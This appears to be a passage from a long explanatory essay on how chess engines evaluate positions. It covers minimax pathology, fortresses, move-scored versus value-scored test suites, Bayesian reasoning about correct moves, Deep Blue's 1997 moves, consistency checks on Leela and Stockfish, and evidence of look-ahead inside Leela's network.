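Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards, have studied the same problem in general terms. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee (1994) asked how badly a program can perform if it always takes the action that looks best according to inaccurate estimates. They improved slightly on a result Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987.

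They assumed that the program's estimate for every situation is within ε of the correct value. They also assumed that a reward one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*. The program might overrate the situation after one action by ε and underrate the situation after another by ε. Both lie one step ahead, so a single wrong choice costs at most 2γε. The program can make another such mistake at the next step, when its cost counts for γ times as much, and so on. Adding these costs gives

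greatest possible loss = 2γε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 1.8 when γ = 0.9 and at most 19.8 when γ = 0.99. Chess doesn't discount a win for taking longer, so γ would be 1 and the formula would give no limit. The loss can't exceed one point because a game is worth only one point, but a player with a won position could still lose all of it.

Singh and Yee also warned that a program can fail completely and still have only a small loss by this measure. If a goal worth 1 is fifty steps away and γ is 0.9, it is worth only about 0.005 at the start, so a program that never reached it would lose almost nothing. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extended this type of analysis to minimax tasks, which are closer to chess.

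The formula describes the worst case, and programs often do much better. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* traced this to the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the alternative. If both estimates are off by less than half the gap, the program always chooses correctly, even if the errors are large in absolute terms. If the gap is tiny, the program may choose wrongly, but the mistake loses little value.

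Farahmand demonstrated this on a simple task in which a program moves along a chain of 500 positions and improves its estimates in repeated passes. After k passes, the error in the estimates shrank roughly in proportion to 0.95^k. The loss from the program's choices shrank much faster, roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). After fifty passes, these factors are about 0.077 for the error and 0.009 for the loss.

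He also proved a general result for tasks with two actions, which depends on how often the program meets small gaps. For some number ζ (zeta), the probability of a gap between zero and t must be at most a constant times t to the power ζ, so a higher ζ means that small gaps are rarer. The loss is then at most a constant times ε to the power 1 + ζ. If ζ is 1, halving the largest error cuts this limit to a quarter. If ζ is 0, which assumes nothing about the gaps, it only cuts the limit in half.

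In chess, the true values of two moves can differ only by 0, 0.5 or 1. An engine whose evaluations were all within 0.25 of the true value would never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. But any move that does change the true value loses at least half a point against perfect play.

In a fortress, the engine's error is about 0.5, well above the 0.25 limit, because the true value is 0.5 but the engine's score corresponds to nearly 1 for one side and nearly 0 for the other. Farahmand's guarantee doesn't cover such a position, but that doesn't imply that the engine will choose a wrong move. The guarantee has to allow for errors in opposite directions, whereas in a finished fortress nearly all the errors are in the same direction.

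### Why deeper search usually helps

Search also changes the errors, and it can make them worse. In 1980, Donald Beal built a simple mathematical model, intending to show that minimax makes evaluations more reliable. But the values that minimax passed back to the root were slightly less reliable than the static evaluations it started from, as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount in *Search versus Knowledge*. When a deeper search leads to worse decisions, researchers call this *minimax pathology*.

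Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, explain how this can happen. Imagine a game without draws in which the player to move always has two moves, and a static evaluation that gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The chance that a search one move deep gives the wrong result then depends on the position:

| True values of the player's two moves | Chance of a wrong result after searching one move ahead |
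|---|---|
| Both win | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| One wins, one loses | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Both lose | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

In the lost position, one mistake in the player's favour is enough to make the position look won, so searching nearly doubles the error rate. Searching helps in the other positions. Zuckerman and colleagues conclude that any game both players can win should contain some positions where searching deeper does harm.

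*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) showed that the problem could affect a whole game. Nau used a game invented by Judea Pearl and played on a large square board. Each square contains a 1 or a 0, chosen at random. One player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, then the other does the same horizontally, and they alternate until a single square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The static evaluation counts the 1s still on the board.

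Nau then changed only the way the squares were filled. In his *incremental* version, he gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1. A final square contained a 1 if the moves leading to it had a positive total. Positions close together in the tree shared most of their moves, so they tended to be of similar strength. The table shows how often a player found the winning move when one move won and the other lost, with fourteen moves left in the game:

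| Search depth | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, searching twelve moves deep was no better than tossing a coin, even though the evaluation, a count of 1s, became much more accurate near the end. Nau suggested that chess behaves more like the incremental game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions.

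Pearl disagreed. Sadikov and colleagues report his argument that a single bad move can ruin almost any chess position, so neighbouring positions are not similar enough to explain why search works. He thought search works because chess is full of traps that end the game early, and the engine can evaluate positions close to a trap more reliably. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), Nau and others later identified three conditions that make pathology worse: many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. Chess engines have thousands of distinct scores, and chess positions usually resemble their neighbours.

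Zuckerman and colleagues cite an earlier study that found pathology in 5.5% to 9.2% of the positions in chess endgame databases, although deeper search helped overall.

Sadikov and colleagues tested the explanations on real chess positions, using the ending of king and rook against king. They started with a database that gives the exact number of moves to checkmate, then added random errors to the numbers. A minimax program used these corrupted numbers to search up to 32 half-moves ahead. They could then compare its evaluations with the correct ones at every depth.

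Deeper search hardly improved the evaluations and often made them worse, even though this ending has similar neighbouring positions and plenty of chances to blunder. The program consistently underestimated how long checkmate would take. White chooses the move with the lowest estimate, and the lowest of several inaccurate estimates is usually too low. If ten moves lead to checkmate equally fast and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one move, the lowest estimate will on average be about 1.5 moves too low.

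Most of this bias appeared at the first step of the search, and it affected all moves by about the same amount. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted it, the remaining error fell sharply with depth, provided that the original errors were not too large. They also had the program play White in all 25,233 winning positions against a perfect defence. Deeper search brought it closer to the shortest possible win until the improvement levelled off. When the original errors had a standard deviation above three moves, however, the program couldn't give checkmate within the fifty-move limit.

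So the program's evaluations could get worse while its moves got better. The experiment covers only one simple ending, and *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* notes that nobody knew how far the result applied elsewhere. The errors were random, whereas an engine that misjudges a fortress makes the same mistake every time. But both kinds of error do little harm as long as they affect all the moves about equally.

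### Why developers leave such scores alone

Engine developers usually test a change by having the new version play many games against the old one, and they keep the change if the new version scores better. This measures the quality of the moves, so a correction that changes the evaluation of every move by the same amount doesn't improve the score. If a developer made an engine show 0.00 in the Penrose position without changing its moves, the test could not detect any improvement.

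Chess programmers learned early that a program could win without the most accurate evaluation. Nau wrote in 1982 that the most successful programs searched as deeply as possible, even if this meant using a faster but less accurate evaluation. *Computer Chess and Search* gives an example from the 1980 world computer championship, where Belle, which used special hardware to search faster, tied with Chaos, which examined only selected moves. Belle then won the playoff convincingly. The survey calls this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search can more than make up for missing knowledge.

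Developers have ways to look for fortresses. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, proposed a partly automatic method based on an ordinary engine's search. Like the rule that Illescas later suggested to Campbell, it treats a steady evaluation as a sign of a fortress, because in a won position the score should change as the search gets deeper. They left open whether building the method into a top engine would be practical.

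A contributor to the forum thread *Endgame fortress handling* suggested checking whether the score had risen by at least 50 centipawns over the last ten moves. Checking for any rise would not be enough, because the score still changes a little in a fortress as the pieces move.

Even a reliable detector would be hard to justify by game results. If it saved half a point in one game in a thousand, the engine's average score would rise by 0.0005 points per game, or about a third of an Elo point. If 64% of the test games were draws, it would take about 1.4 million games for that improvement to be twice the standard error of the average score.

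A fortress detector that worked only some of the time could even make the engine weaker. If it recognised a fortress after quiet moves but not after a pawn push, an attacking engine would score the quiet moves at zero and the pawn push above zero. It would then push the pawn, as Rybka did when its search reached the fifty-move limit.

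## What a right move in a test position is evidence of

Measuring an engine's strength through matches takes many games, so programmers also use *test suites*, which are collections of positions with a known best move. The engine analyses each position for a fixed time and earns a point if it chooses the listed move. Under this *move scoring*, an engine that finds the drawing move in a fortress but evaluates the position as lost earns the same point as one that has recognised the draw.

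### How a test suite awards a point

Crafty, one of the programs in Albillo's trials, has its test code in the file *test.c*, which the free operating system Debian distributes. The tester supplies a list of positions, each with one or more best moves or moves to avoid. Crafty searches each position up to a limit of time or depth, and the code then compares the first move of the principal variation with the listed moves. Crafty earns the point if its move is among the best moves or, where the list gives moves to avoid, is not among those. The code does not check the evaluation or the rest of the line.

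This method would have given Crafty 12.7 a score of one out of two on the studies by Zakhodyakin and Chekhover, although the engine misjudged both positions in the same way.

The best-known early suite is the Bratko-Kopec test, which Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published in 1982. Twelve of its 24 positions are tactical, and in the other twelve the best move is a *lever*, a pawn move that challenges the opponent's pawns. In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec noted the program's choice after 30, 60, 90 and 120 seconds and gave a full point if the choice at 120 seconds was the listed move. A program that had switched to another move by then still got a quarter, a third or half a point if it had last chosen the listed move at 30, 60 or 90 seconds respectively.

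A table converts the total into a rating. For example, 9 to 12 points corresponds to 2000–2199, and 17 or more to at least 2400. Benn and Kopec tried the test on six commercial programs in the early 1990s. Four of them also had ratings on a Swedish list, based on hundreds of games for each program. The test overrated all four by about 170 to 260 points, but put them in the same order as the list, apart from a tie between two. This agreement is encouraging for such a short test, although a random ranking would match the list that well about one time in twelve.

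The number of correct moves across many positions can be evidence of playing strength, which the suite was meant to measure. But a single correct move isn't necessarily evidence of why the program chose it.

### Luck, tuning and second-best moves

In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited*, Marsland compared the results of 21 programs, most of them applicants for the 1989 world computer championship. Three programs solved all twelve tactical positions, but none solved more than eight of the lever positions. No program solved position 2, and only three solved position 9. In position 23, where Black should push a pawn to f6, only Awit'83 found the move, and according to Marsland that program had a mixed record in actual games.

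Marsland thought the few programs that solved these hardest positions might have been lucky. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so if 21 programs each chose a move at random, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of them picked the listed move. Programs don't choose at random, and most of these chose the same wrong move in position 23, but one success among 21 is still weak evidence that the successful program had chess knowledge that the others lacked.

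He found better evidence in patterns of success across positions. Only Mephisto solved both position 9 and position 20, and fourteen programs failed both, so he suggested that Mephisto might contain special knowledge about pawns.

A programmer can also adjust a program until it solves the test. Marsland had little doubt that the top programs could be tuned to solve all twelve tactical positions, but he asked how this would affect their play in other positions. Benn and Kopec could not tell from the scores alone why their six programs did much better than most of those tested a decade earlier. The programs and hardware might have improved, or the programmers might have trained their programs on these 24 positions, which had been public for years.

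Programs with similar scores can also differ in strength. Belle scored 18.25 in the original test in 1981, and Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, scored 17 in Marsland's comparison. Yet Marsland was sure that 1989 programs with scores like Belle's were stronger than Belle had been in 1981.

Marsland's last criticism was that a program that chooses a sound second-best move gets the same zero as one that blunders. He suggested that the quality of these alternatives might be more informative about a program than the number of best moves it finds. The Strategic Test Suite, a later collection of about a thousand positions by Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan, partly addresses this criticism. In its current form, each move can earn up to 1000 points, so a good alternative gets partial credit, but the score still depends only on the move.

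### Positions solved for the wrong reasons

In September 2018, Corbit gave five engines a set of twenty difficult studies and an hour of computing time. He counted a position as solved if at least one engine chose the listed move, and by that count sixteen were solved. Martan (2018), in *Kornrade Test*, objected that engines often "solve" fortresses and *zugzwang* positions for the wrong reasons. In *zugzwang*, a player would be fine if it were the opponent's turn to move. Martan wanted the evaluation and the line to be right as well as the move.

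Corbit's output included two examples of right moves with wrong evaluations. In the study Stubbornness, White draws by starting with 1.Kc3. The engine chose this move but scored the position −3.96. In another study, Roundabout, White can win by starting with a knight check on e1. The engine found the check but scored the position 0.00. Martan could not get an engine on his own computer to show a winning score for Roundabout either, or more than the first five moves of the solution.

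The engine's evaluations of the other fourteen solved positions at least indicated the right result. Its evaluations of the four unsolved positions were wrong too. Move scoring therefore gives sixteen out of twenty, and *value scoring*, which marks the evaluation instead of the move, gives fourteen.

Corbit at first defended the −3.96. The score had stayed the same over many half-moves of search, so he inferred that the position was drawn. He was applying Illescas's rule himself to the engine's output, while the engine still reported a losing score. Martan asked since when a losing evaluation counts as correct when the result is a draw. He added that the score would stay there for about a hundred moves, because Black could push a pawn just before the fifty-move limit and restart the count.

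Test designers can remove some bad positions without changing the marking. Martan, in *New test set 'pure'*, cut ten positions from another of Corbit's collections in October 2023 because the best move was not clearly better than the second best. In one of them, White mates fastest with 1.Kf6, but 1.Kf8 also wins, because 1...Bb8 2.Ke7 Ba7 returns to the original position and White has lost only two moves. An engine that played 1.Kf8 would fail the position if the suite listed only 1.Kf6 as correct.

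Given fifteen seconds per position, Crystal solved 110 of the remaining 128 and Leela Chess Zero solved 79. Crystal is a version of Stockfish that Joseph Ellis modified to solve difficult positions. Martan's selection makes a correct answer harder to reach by accident, but we can't tell from the totals how many of the 110 came with a correct evaluation.

### How far one right move should change an opinion

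Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the testers' complaint more precise. Take a drawn position, and say for the moment that an engine understands it if it chooses moves because they keep the draw. Let p be the probability that such an engine finds the right move, and q the probability that an engine without this understanding finds it anyway. Then

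odds of understanding after the move = odds before × p / q

Suppose an observer starts with even odds, p is 1 and q is 0.9. After the right move, the odds are 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 to 1, which raises the observer's probability from 50% to 53%.

A q of 0.9 is realistic for Zakhodyakin's study. All eleven of Albillo's program versions played 1.g5+, and none of the scores he listed came near a draw. In Chekhover's study, none of five found 1.Bg4. A common way to estimate a probability from so few trials is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a q of 12/13, or 0.92, for the first study and 1/7, or 0.14, for the second. The estimates are rough, particularly because several versions came from the same programmers and probably shared code. Even so, the two right moves would deserve very different weight:

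| What the engine finds | Chance without understanding | Probability of understanding, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.g5+ in Zakhodyakin's study | 0.92 | 52% |
| 1.Bg4 in Chekhover's study | 0.14 | 88% |
| Five only-moves, each with a chance of 0.8 | 0.33 | 75% |
| Twelve only-moves, each with a chance of 0.8 | 0.07 | 94% |

An *only-move* is the one move that preserves the result. The last two rows show why Albillo insisted that White has to find more than the first move. Even with a 0.8 chance of finding each move by accident, an engine would have only about a 0.07 chance of finding all twelve, so an engine that finds them all probably did not do so by accident.

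The multiplication assumes that the successes are independent, so that finding one move does not make an engine without understanding more likely to find the next. That assumption is often false. If a single habit, such as a reluctance to give up a certain pawn, produces all twelve moves, the chance of the whole sequence is still 0.8, and the observer should be only 56% confident that the engine understands the position. Chess Genius 5.0 gives some reason for caution, because it found Zakhodyakin's whole solution but still scored the fortress as lost.

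The starting odds matter as well. An observer who initially gave the engine a 10% chance of understanding the position would reach 62% after twelve independent only-moves, rather than 94%.

The evaluation is evidence too, and it can outweigh a long run of good moves. Suppose an engine that understands a fortress would still show a losing score one time in twenty, and an engine that doesn't would show one nine times in ten. A losing score then divides the odds that the engine understands the fortress by 18. After twelve only-moves and a losing score, the observer who began at 50% is at about 45%. The one-in-twenty figure is an assumption, and anyone who thinks an engine can understand a position and still report a losing score would put it higher.

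When every legal move is correct, p and q are both 1 and the odds don't change. Zahavy and colleagues give an example, a second Penrose position in which White has only two legal moves. Both are king moves and both draw, so a program that chose at random would get full marks. In the better-known Penrose position, an ordinary engine avoids the losing pawn moves simply because it finds the checkmates. Its q is therefore close to 1, and a king move is almost no evidence of understanding.

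### DeepMind's value-scored positions

Zahavy and colleagues used value scoring in 2023 to test engines on positions of this kind. Their *Penrose set* has 53 positions. Twenty-nine are the two Penrose positions and variations on them, and the rest are fortresses and other blocked positions, some from books and some that they composed. Each position has a true value of 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program gets a point if its evaluation after the search is within 0.25 of that value. For a draw, any evaluation from 0.25 to 0.75 gets the point. On Stockfish 15.1's scale, 0.75 is a score of about +1.00.

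They also ran the same programs on the Strategic Test Suite and on a *Challenge set* of puzzles that tend to defeat engines. In the Challenge set, a program has to find every move of the solution to get its point. The engines had twenty minutes per move, and AlphaZero made 100 million passes through its search tree:

| Program | Penrose set (marks the value) | Challenge set (marks all the moves) | Strategic Test Suite (marks one move) |
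|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32.23% | 46.67% | 97.43% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.60% | 51.26% | 99.45% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.49% | 53.33% | 99.18% |
| AlphaZero, fully trained | 45.28% | 30.00% | 96.96% |

Stockfish 15 almost always named a good move in the Strategic Test Suite but misjudged more than two-fifths of the Penrose set. The 43-point gap reflects differences between the positions as well as the difference between scoring moves and scoring evaluations. The Strategic Test Suite consists of ordinary strategic problems, and Zahavy and colleagues note that its solutions had been verified with Stockfish, so the test partly measured Stockfish's agreement with itself. Stockfish 15 scored only 51.26% on the Challenge set, which also scores moves but has unusual positions and longer solutions, so much of the gap must come from the choice of positions.

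A right move and a wrong value in the same position would be cleaner evidence. Zahavy and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster who tested several Leela networks on fortresses. In many cases Leela missed the solution because it had not searched the right move enough. In others it found the solution but misjudged the position.

Value scoring can also give a high score to a program that doesn't understand the positions. Of the 53 positions in the Penrose set, 46 are draws, so a program that always answered "draw" would score 87%, far more than any engine in the table. The engines' low scores do show that they misjudge these positions, but a high score would not be enough to show that an engine understands them.

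More computing time helped only somewhat. With two minutes per move instead of twenty, Stockfish 15 got 42.30% of the Penrose set right. AlphaZero improved from 40.88% to 45.28% when it made a hundred times as many passes.

Zahavy and colleagues trained one network to act as ten players with different styles, mainly to test whether a varied team does better than a single program. The strongest player solved 50.31% of the Penrose set on its own. The team solved 54.72% if a position counted as solved whenever any of the ten was right, and some of its players solved both of Penrose's own positions without having trained on them. But when the program had to choose which player to use, it scored 49.69%. It had no reliable way to tell which of the ten evaluations was correct.

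The engines in this comparison are old, and the newest versions would probably get different results on these 53 positions. But newer engines still misjudge fortresses, as Stockfish's 2025 game against Leela showed.

### Right values that a program learned narrowly

In another experiment, Zahavy and colleagues used a version of AlphaZero with a training setup that takes less than a day instead of a week. It answered only 3.64% of the Penrose set correctly with a million passes per position. That figure fits two correct answers out of 55 better than two out of 53, so the set may have changed slightly between experiments.

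In the original Penrose position, the engine's policy output gave the legal moves roughly equal probabilities. Its value output wrongly predicted a win for White, and its evaluation after the search wrongly indicated a loss.

AlphaZero then practised, starting half of its training games from the normal opening position and half from a position in the Penrose or Challenge set. It had to learn from the results of these games, because nobody gave it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose to 96.23%, or 51 out of 53. Always answering "draw" would score 46, so AlphaZero must have got at least five of the seven decisive positions right. In the original Penrose position, it now evaluated the king moves as draws and the pawn moves as losses, even before searching.

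The program needed help from the fifty-move rule to solve the last two positions. Until then, every practice game had started with the rule's move count at zero. When some games started with the count at 20, 40, 60 or 80 half-moves, the program reached the draw sooner and more often, and it then scored 100%.

These results answer one part of Penrose's argument. Zahavy and colleagues point out that an ordinary computation, learning by trial and error, can produce the correct evaluation, so nothing about these positions is beyond computers in principle. But a program that has practised a position might have learned something general about fortresses or only something about that position. To find out, they held some positions back:

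| Practice positions | Test positions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36 chosen at random from the Penrose set | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| All 36 that are not versions of the original Penrose position | The original Penrose position and its 16 variations | 11.76% |

With the random split, the program had usually trained on positions similar to each test position, perhaps with the same locked pawns and one bishop more or fewer, and it got 15 of 17 right. When it had not trained on the original Penrose position or any of its variations, it got two right.

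The 88.24% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "draw" would be expected to do about as well. But the program scored only 11.76% on the test in which 15 of the 17 positions are draws, where answering "draw" every time would also have scored 88.24%, so it had not learned to call every strange position a draw. It had learned which results followed from the particular pawn structures it had practised, rather than how to recognise a fortress in general.

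A correct evaluation, like a correct move, can therefore be limited to positions the program knows. Someone who tested this program only on those positions would see the right move, the right evaluation and even the right verdict on the alternatives. Its weakness appeared only on an unfamiliar fortress, which is why testers also vary positions to check whether an engine's answers stay consistent.

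### Kasparov and Deep Blue

People also draw conclusions from single moves outside test suites, as world champion Garry Kasparov did publicly in 1997. He lost that year's match against Deep Blue, and two of the machine's moves stand out in Klein's account of it.

In the second game, Deep Blue could have gone after a pawn with 37.Qb6. It played 37.Be4 instead, which improved its position but brought no immediate gain. Kasparov could not believe that a computer would pass up the pawn, and he hinted that a person had intervened. After the match, he wrote in *Time* magazine that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" and that no other program had since been able to judge the position correctly.

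Klein tested this on a modern computer with Rebel 8, a commercial program from 1996 with a reputation for good positional judgement. Initially Rebel ranked 37.Qb6 first and 37.Be4 outside its top four, but after a few hours it ranked 37.Be4 first. The trial shows that a program written before the match could find the move without human help, though not that Rebel would have found it in a game at the time, because Klein's computer was far faster than the home computers of 1997. Kasparov later wrote that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology, and that current programs find the best move in seconds.

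In terms of Bayes' rule, Kasparov underestimated q, the probability that a computer would play 37.Be4 unaided. Klein suggests this was because he had prepared with Fritz, a program known for taking pawns and for weaker positional judgement than its rivals. Fritz had beaten Deep Blue's predecessor at the 1995 computer championship, so Deep Blue may not have looked like a better judge of positions. But after the first match against Kasparov in 1996, IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve Deep Blue's evaluation. The move was therefore much less surprising from the new Deep Blue than it would have been from Fritz.

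The other move came in the first game, when Deep Blue played 44...Rd1. Kasparov and his team analysed at length why it had played this instead of 44...Rf5, and concluded that it must have found a checkmate twenty or more moves away. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's creators, says in his memoir, as summarised by Klein, that the move was the result of a bug.

Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Deep Blue's source code and hardware design are not public and the explanation comes from one of the people who built it. But a bug was plausible. Hsu also describes crashes during games, weeks he spent correcting the machine's handling of a single pawn-capture rule, and a "ghost queen" that appeared in a corner of the board under certain conditions and ruined the evaluation. Klein thinks Kasparov's team would have considered a bug much more likely if they had known how hard such a machine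 was to build.

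## Checking an engine's reasons by varying the position and examining the network

Stockfish and Leela are free to download, so researchers can run experiments to find out why they choose a move. They can change the position in ways that shouldn't affect the answer and compare the results. With a network such as Leela's, they can also alter the calculation partway through and see whether it still produces the move. Outsiders can't run such tests to find out why Deep Blue played 44...Rd1, because they can't rerun it.

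### Positions that must have the same value

Even where no tablebase can check an engine's evaluation, the rules of chess guarantee that some pairs of positions have the same true value. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used such pairs to test engines in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If an engine evaluates the two positions differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

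The size of the gap also sets a minimum for the error. Suppose Leela, whose evaluations run from −1 to 1, gives one board 0.6 and an equivalent board −0.2. If the correct value for both boards is 0.2, each evaluation is off by 0.4. If it is any other value, one of them is off by more. In general, a gap of d means at least one evaluation is off by d/2 or more.

Fluri and colleagues used four checks. One of them, *position mirroring*, swaps the two sides, so White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's. In any position, this leaves the player to move with exactly the same chances as before.

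*Board transformations* rotate or reflect the board. They do not change the result if there are no pawns, which move in only one direction, and neither side can castle.

The *forced move* check uses positions with only one legal move. Playing that move can't change the result, because the player had no choice, so the evaluation should be the same before and after it.

The *recommended move* check extends this to positions with more than one legal move. An engine's evaluation is meant to reflect best play, so it should hardly change after the engine's preferred move. A small change is normal because the game is one move nearer its end, and the researchers did not count it as a failure.

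The check on board transformations used 200,000 generated positions without pawns, in which both players had the same set of four pieces. It recorded the largest difference in evaluation among the rotated and reflected versions of each position. The other three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Leela examined 400 positions for each evaluation. Stockfish 15.1 examined about 81,000, the number at which it scored roughly evenly against Leela in a match.

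| Check | Leela: gap above 0.05 | Leela: gap above 0.5 | Stockfish: gap above 0.05 | Stockfish: gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |

Large failures were rare for Leela's recommended moves, occurring in 0.03% of positions, or about 120 out of 400,000. Stockfish's figures look worse but are not directly comparable, because the engines' scores are scaled differently. Stockfish's scores convert to a certain win once the estimated chance is high enough, while Leela gives 1 and −1 only for forced checkmates. The same disagreement therefore produces a larger gap for Stockfish.

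In a position from a master game, comparing Leela's estimates before and after its recommended move exposed both a wrong evaluation and a wrong move. Leela recommended that Black move a rook to e8 and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move was a blunder that let White force checkmate.

An engine's evaluation can fail the check without changing its choice of move, because an error that affects every move equally leaves their ranking the same. The percentages therefore measure how often evaluations are unreliable, and it is unknown how many of those errors would have affected play.

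### How much depends on the search

One objection is that these results reflect Leela's network more than the whole engine, whose search can correct the network's errors. When Leela examined a single position, which amounts to using the network's output directly, 3.2% of recommended moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5. The figure fell to 0.07% with 100 positions and to below 0.01% with 3,200.

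A chess player commenting online on the study doubted that Leela was superhuman with so little search. Leela found the winning rook move in both versions of a mirrored position on the commenter's computer after searching about 12,000 positions. The researchers replied that an outside estimate put an earlier version of Leela at about 3000 Elo with only 100 positions. The commenter then accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman at several hundred. But a failure at 400 positions is still weak evidence of what Leela would do with a tournament's thinking time.

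More search reduced failures only gradually. Searching 3,200 positions instead of 400, eight times as many, cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish with its old hand-written formula. This version had to search about 4.1 million positions per evaluation to match Leela's strength. At that setting, only 0.2% of recommended moves produced a gap above 0.5, compared with 1.1% for the network version, so two versions of about equal strength can differ severalfold in consistency. When the researchers cut the hand-written version to 81,000 positions, the share of moves with a gap above 0.5 rose to 1.2%, and failures on board transformations rose from 0.4% to 6.9%. The hand-written version's consistency apparently came from the extra search rather than from the formula.

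The commenter also pointed out that boards full of pieces but without pawns almost never occur in the games Leela learned from. This affects only the board transformations, since the other three checks used positions from real games. Board transformations produced the highest rate of gaps above 0.5 for both engines, so unfamiliar positions probably account for part of the difference.

### Looking for errors on purpose

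Failure rates on random positions also understate how easily someone can deliberately find an error. Fluri and colleagues started with 1,000 random boards and kept those on which Leela's evaluation changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees. They then combined and altered these boards and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. When Leela examined 1,600 positions per evaluation, its evaluations of the original and turned boards differed by more than 0.5 for 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards produced this way, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

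An opponent can exploit errors in the same way. Researchers have beaten strong programs at the board game Go with fairly simple strategies designed for the purpose. Fluri and colleagues cite two methods. Lan and colleagues (2022) compared boards that a person or a stronger program would treat as equivalent, and Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent by having it play against the program it was meant to beat.

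In the best-known weakness, the program's stones form a ring around some of the opponent's. The program evaluates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere while the opponent surrounds and captures it. Unlike the error in the Penrose position, this one keeps the program from distinguishing moves that save the ring from moves that don't, so the program loses.

### Errors that the checks miss

An engine that misjudges a fortress would still pass most of these checks. If it counts the locked-in pieces in the Penrose position at full value, it also does so when the position is mirrored, and its score stays near −30 after the recommended king move. Passing shows only that the engine evaluates related positions alike, and it can be wrong about all of them.

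Repeating the recommended-move check enough times would expose the error, because the score would eventually drop to 0.00, as it did when Cloutier played the position forward. To test whether an engine can recognise fortresses in general, a tester also needs positions with a different structure, like those DeepMind held back from training.

### Later moves inside Leela's network

Consistency checks test an engine without looking inside it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined Leela's network without the search it is normally used with. They asked whether the network uses *look-ahead*, meaning that it takes later moves into account when it rates a move, or only recognises patterns in the current position.

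Leela's network calculates in 15 steps, or *layers*. It keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists in every layer. The policy output then scores each move using the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. This lets researchers test whether the network stores information about a later move in the lists for that move's squares.

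The input format also helps explain the mirroring results. The program turns the board before passing it to the network, so the player to move always starts from the same side. The network therefore receives White's and Black's positions in the same form. If the version Fluri and colleagues tested used this format, Leela's very low failure rate on mirrored positions came from its design rather than from anything it had learned.

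#### How they chose the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with only one winning first move and a listed solution. They discarded every puzzle in which a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least 50% and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

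The first filter removed puzzles that a weak network could solve from obvious features of the position, so a right move on the remaining puzzles was better evidence. It would probably have removed Zakhodyakin's study, because 1.g5+ is easy to find.

In one of the remaining puzzles, White offers a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third half-move of the line, so if the network looks ahead, the numbers it computes for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

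#### What they altered

For each puzzle, the researchers made a second board with one small change, such as an extra pawn or a piece on another square. They picked a change that made the winning move bad for Leela but hardly affected the small network's output. They ran Leela on both boards, copied the numbers for one square in one layer from the changed board into the calculation for the original, and let the calculation continue. If the winning move then became less likely, the numbers for that square had mattered.

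They measured the effect in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the move. Replacing the numbers for the landing square of the third half-move in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

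A second experiment interrupted the path between the two moves. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which pass information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the researchers set to zero only the weight that carried information from the landing square of the third half-move to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the single weight had a smaller effect, so the network must have other ways to find the move.

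The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small separate program, to read information from the activations. It identified the landing square of the third half-move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights. A probe can find information that the network never uses. Altering the activations gives stronger evidence because it shows that the choice of move depends on them.

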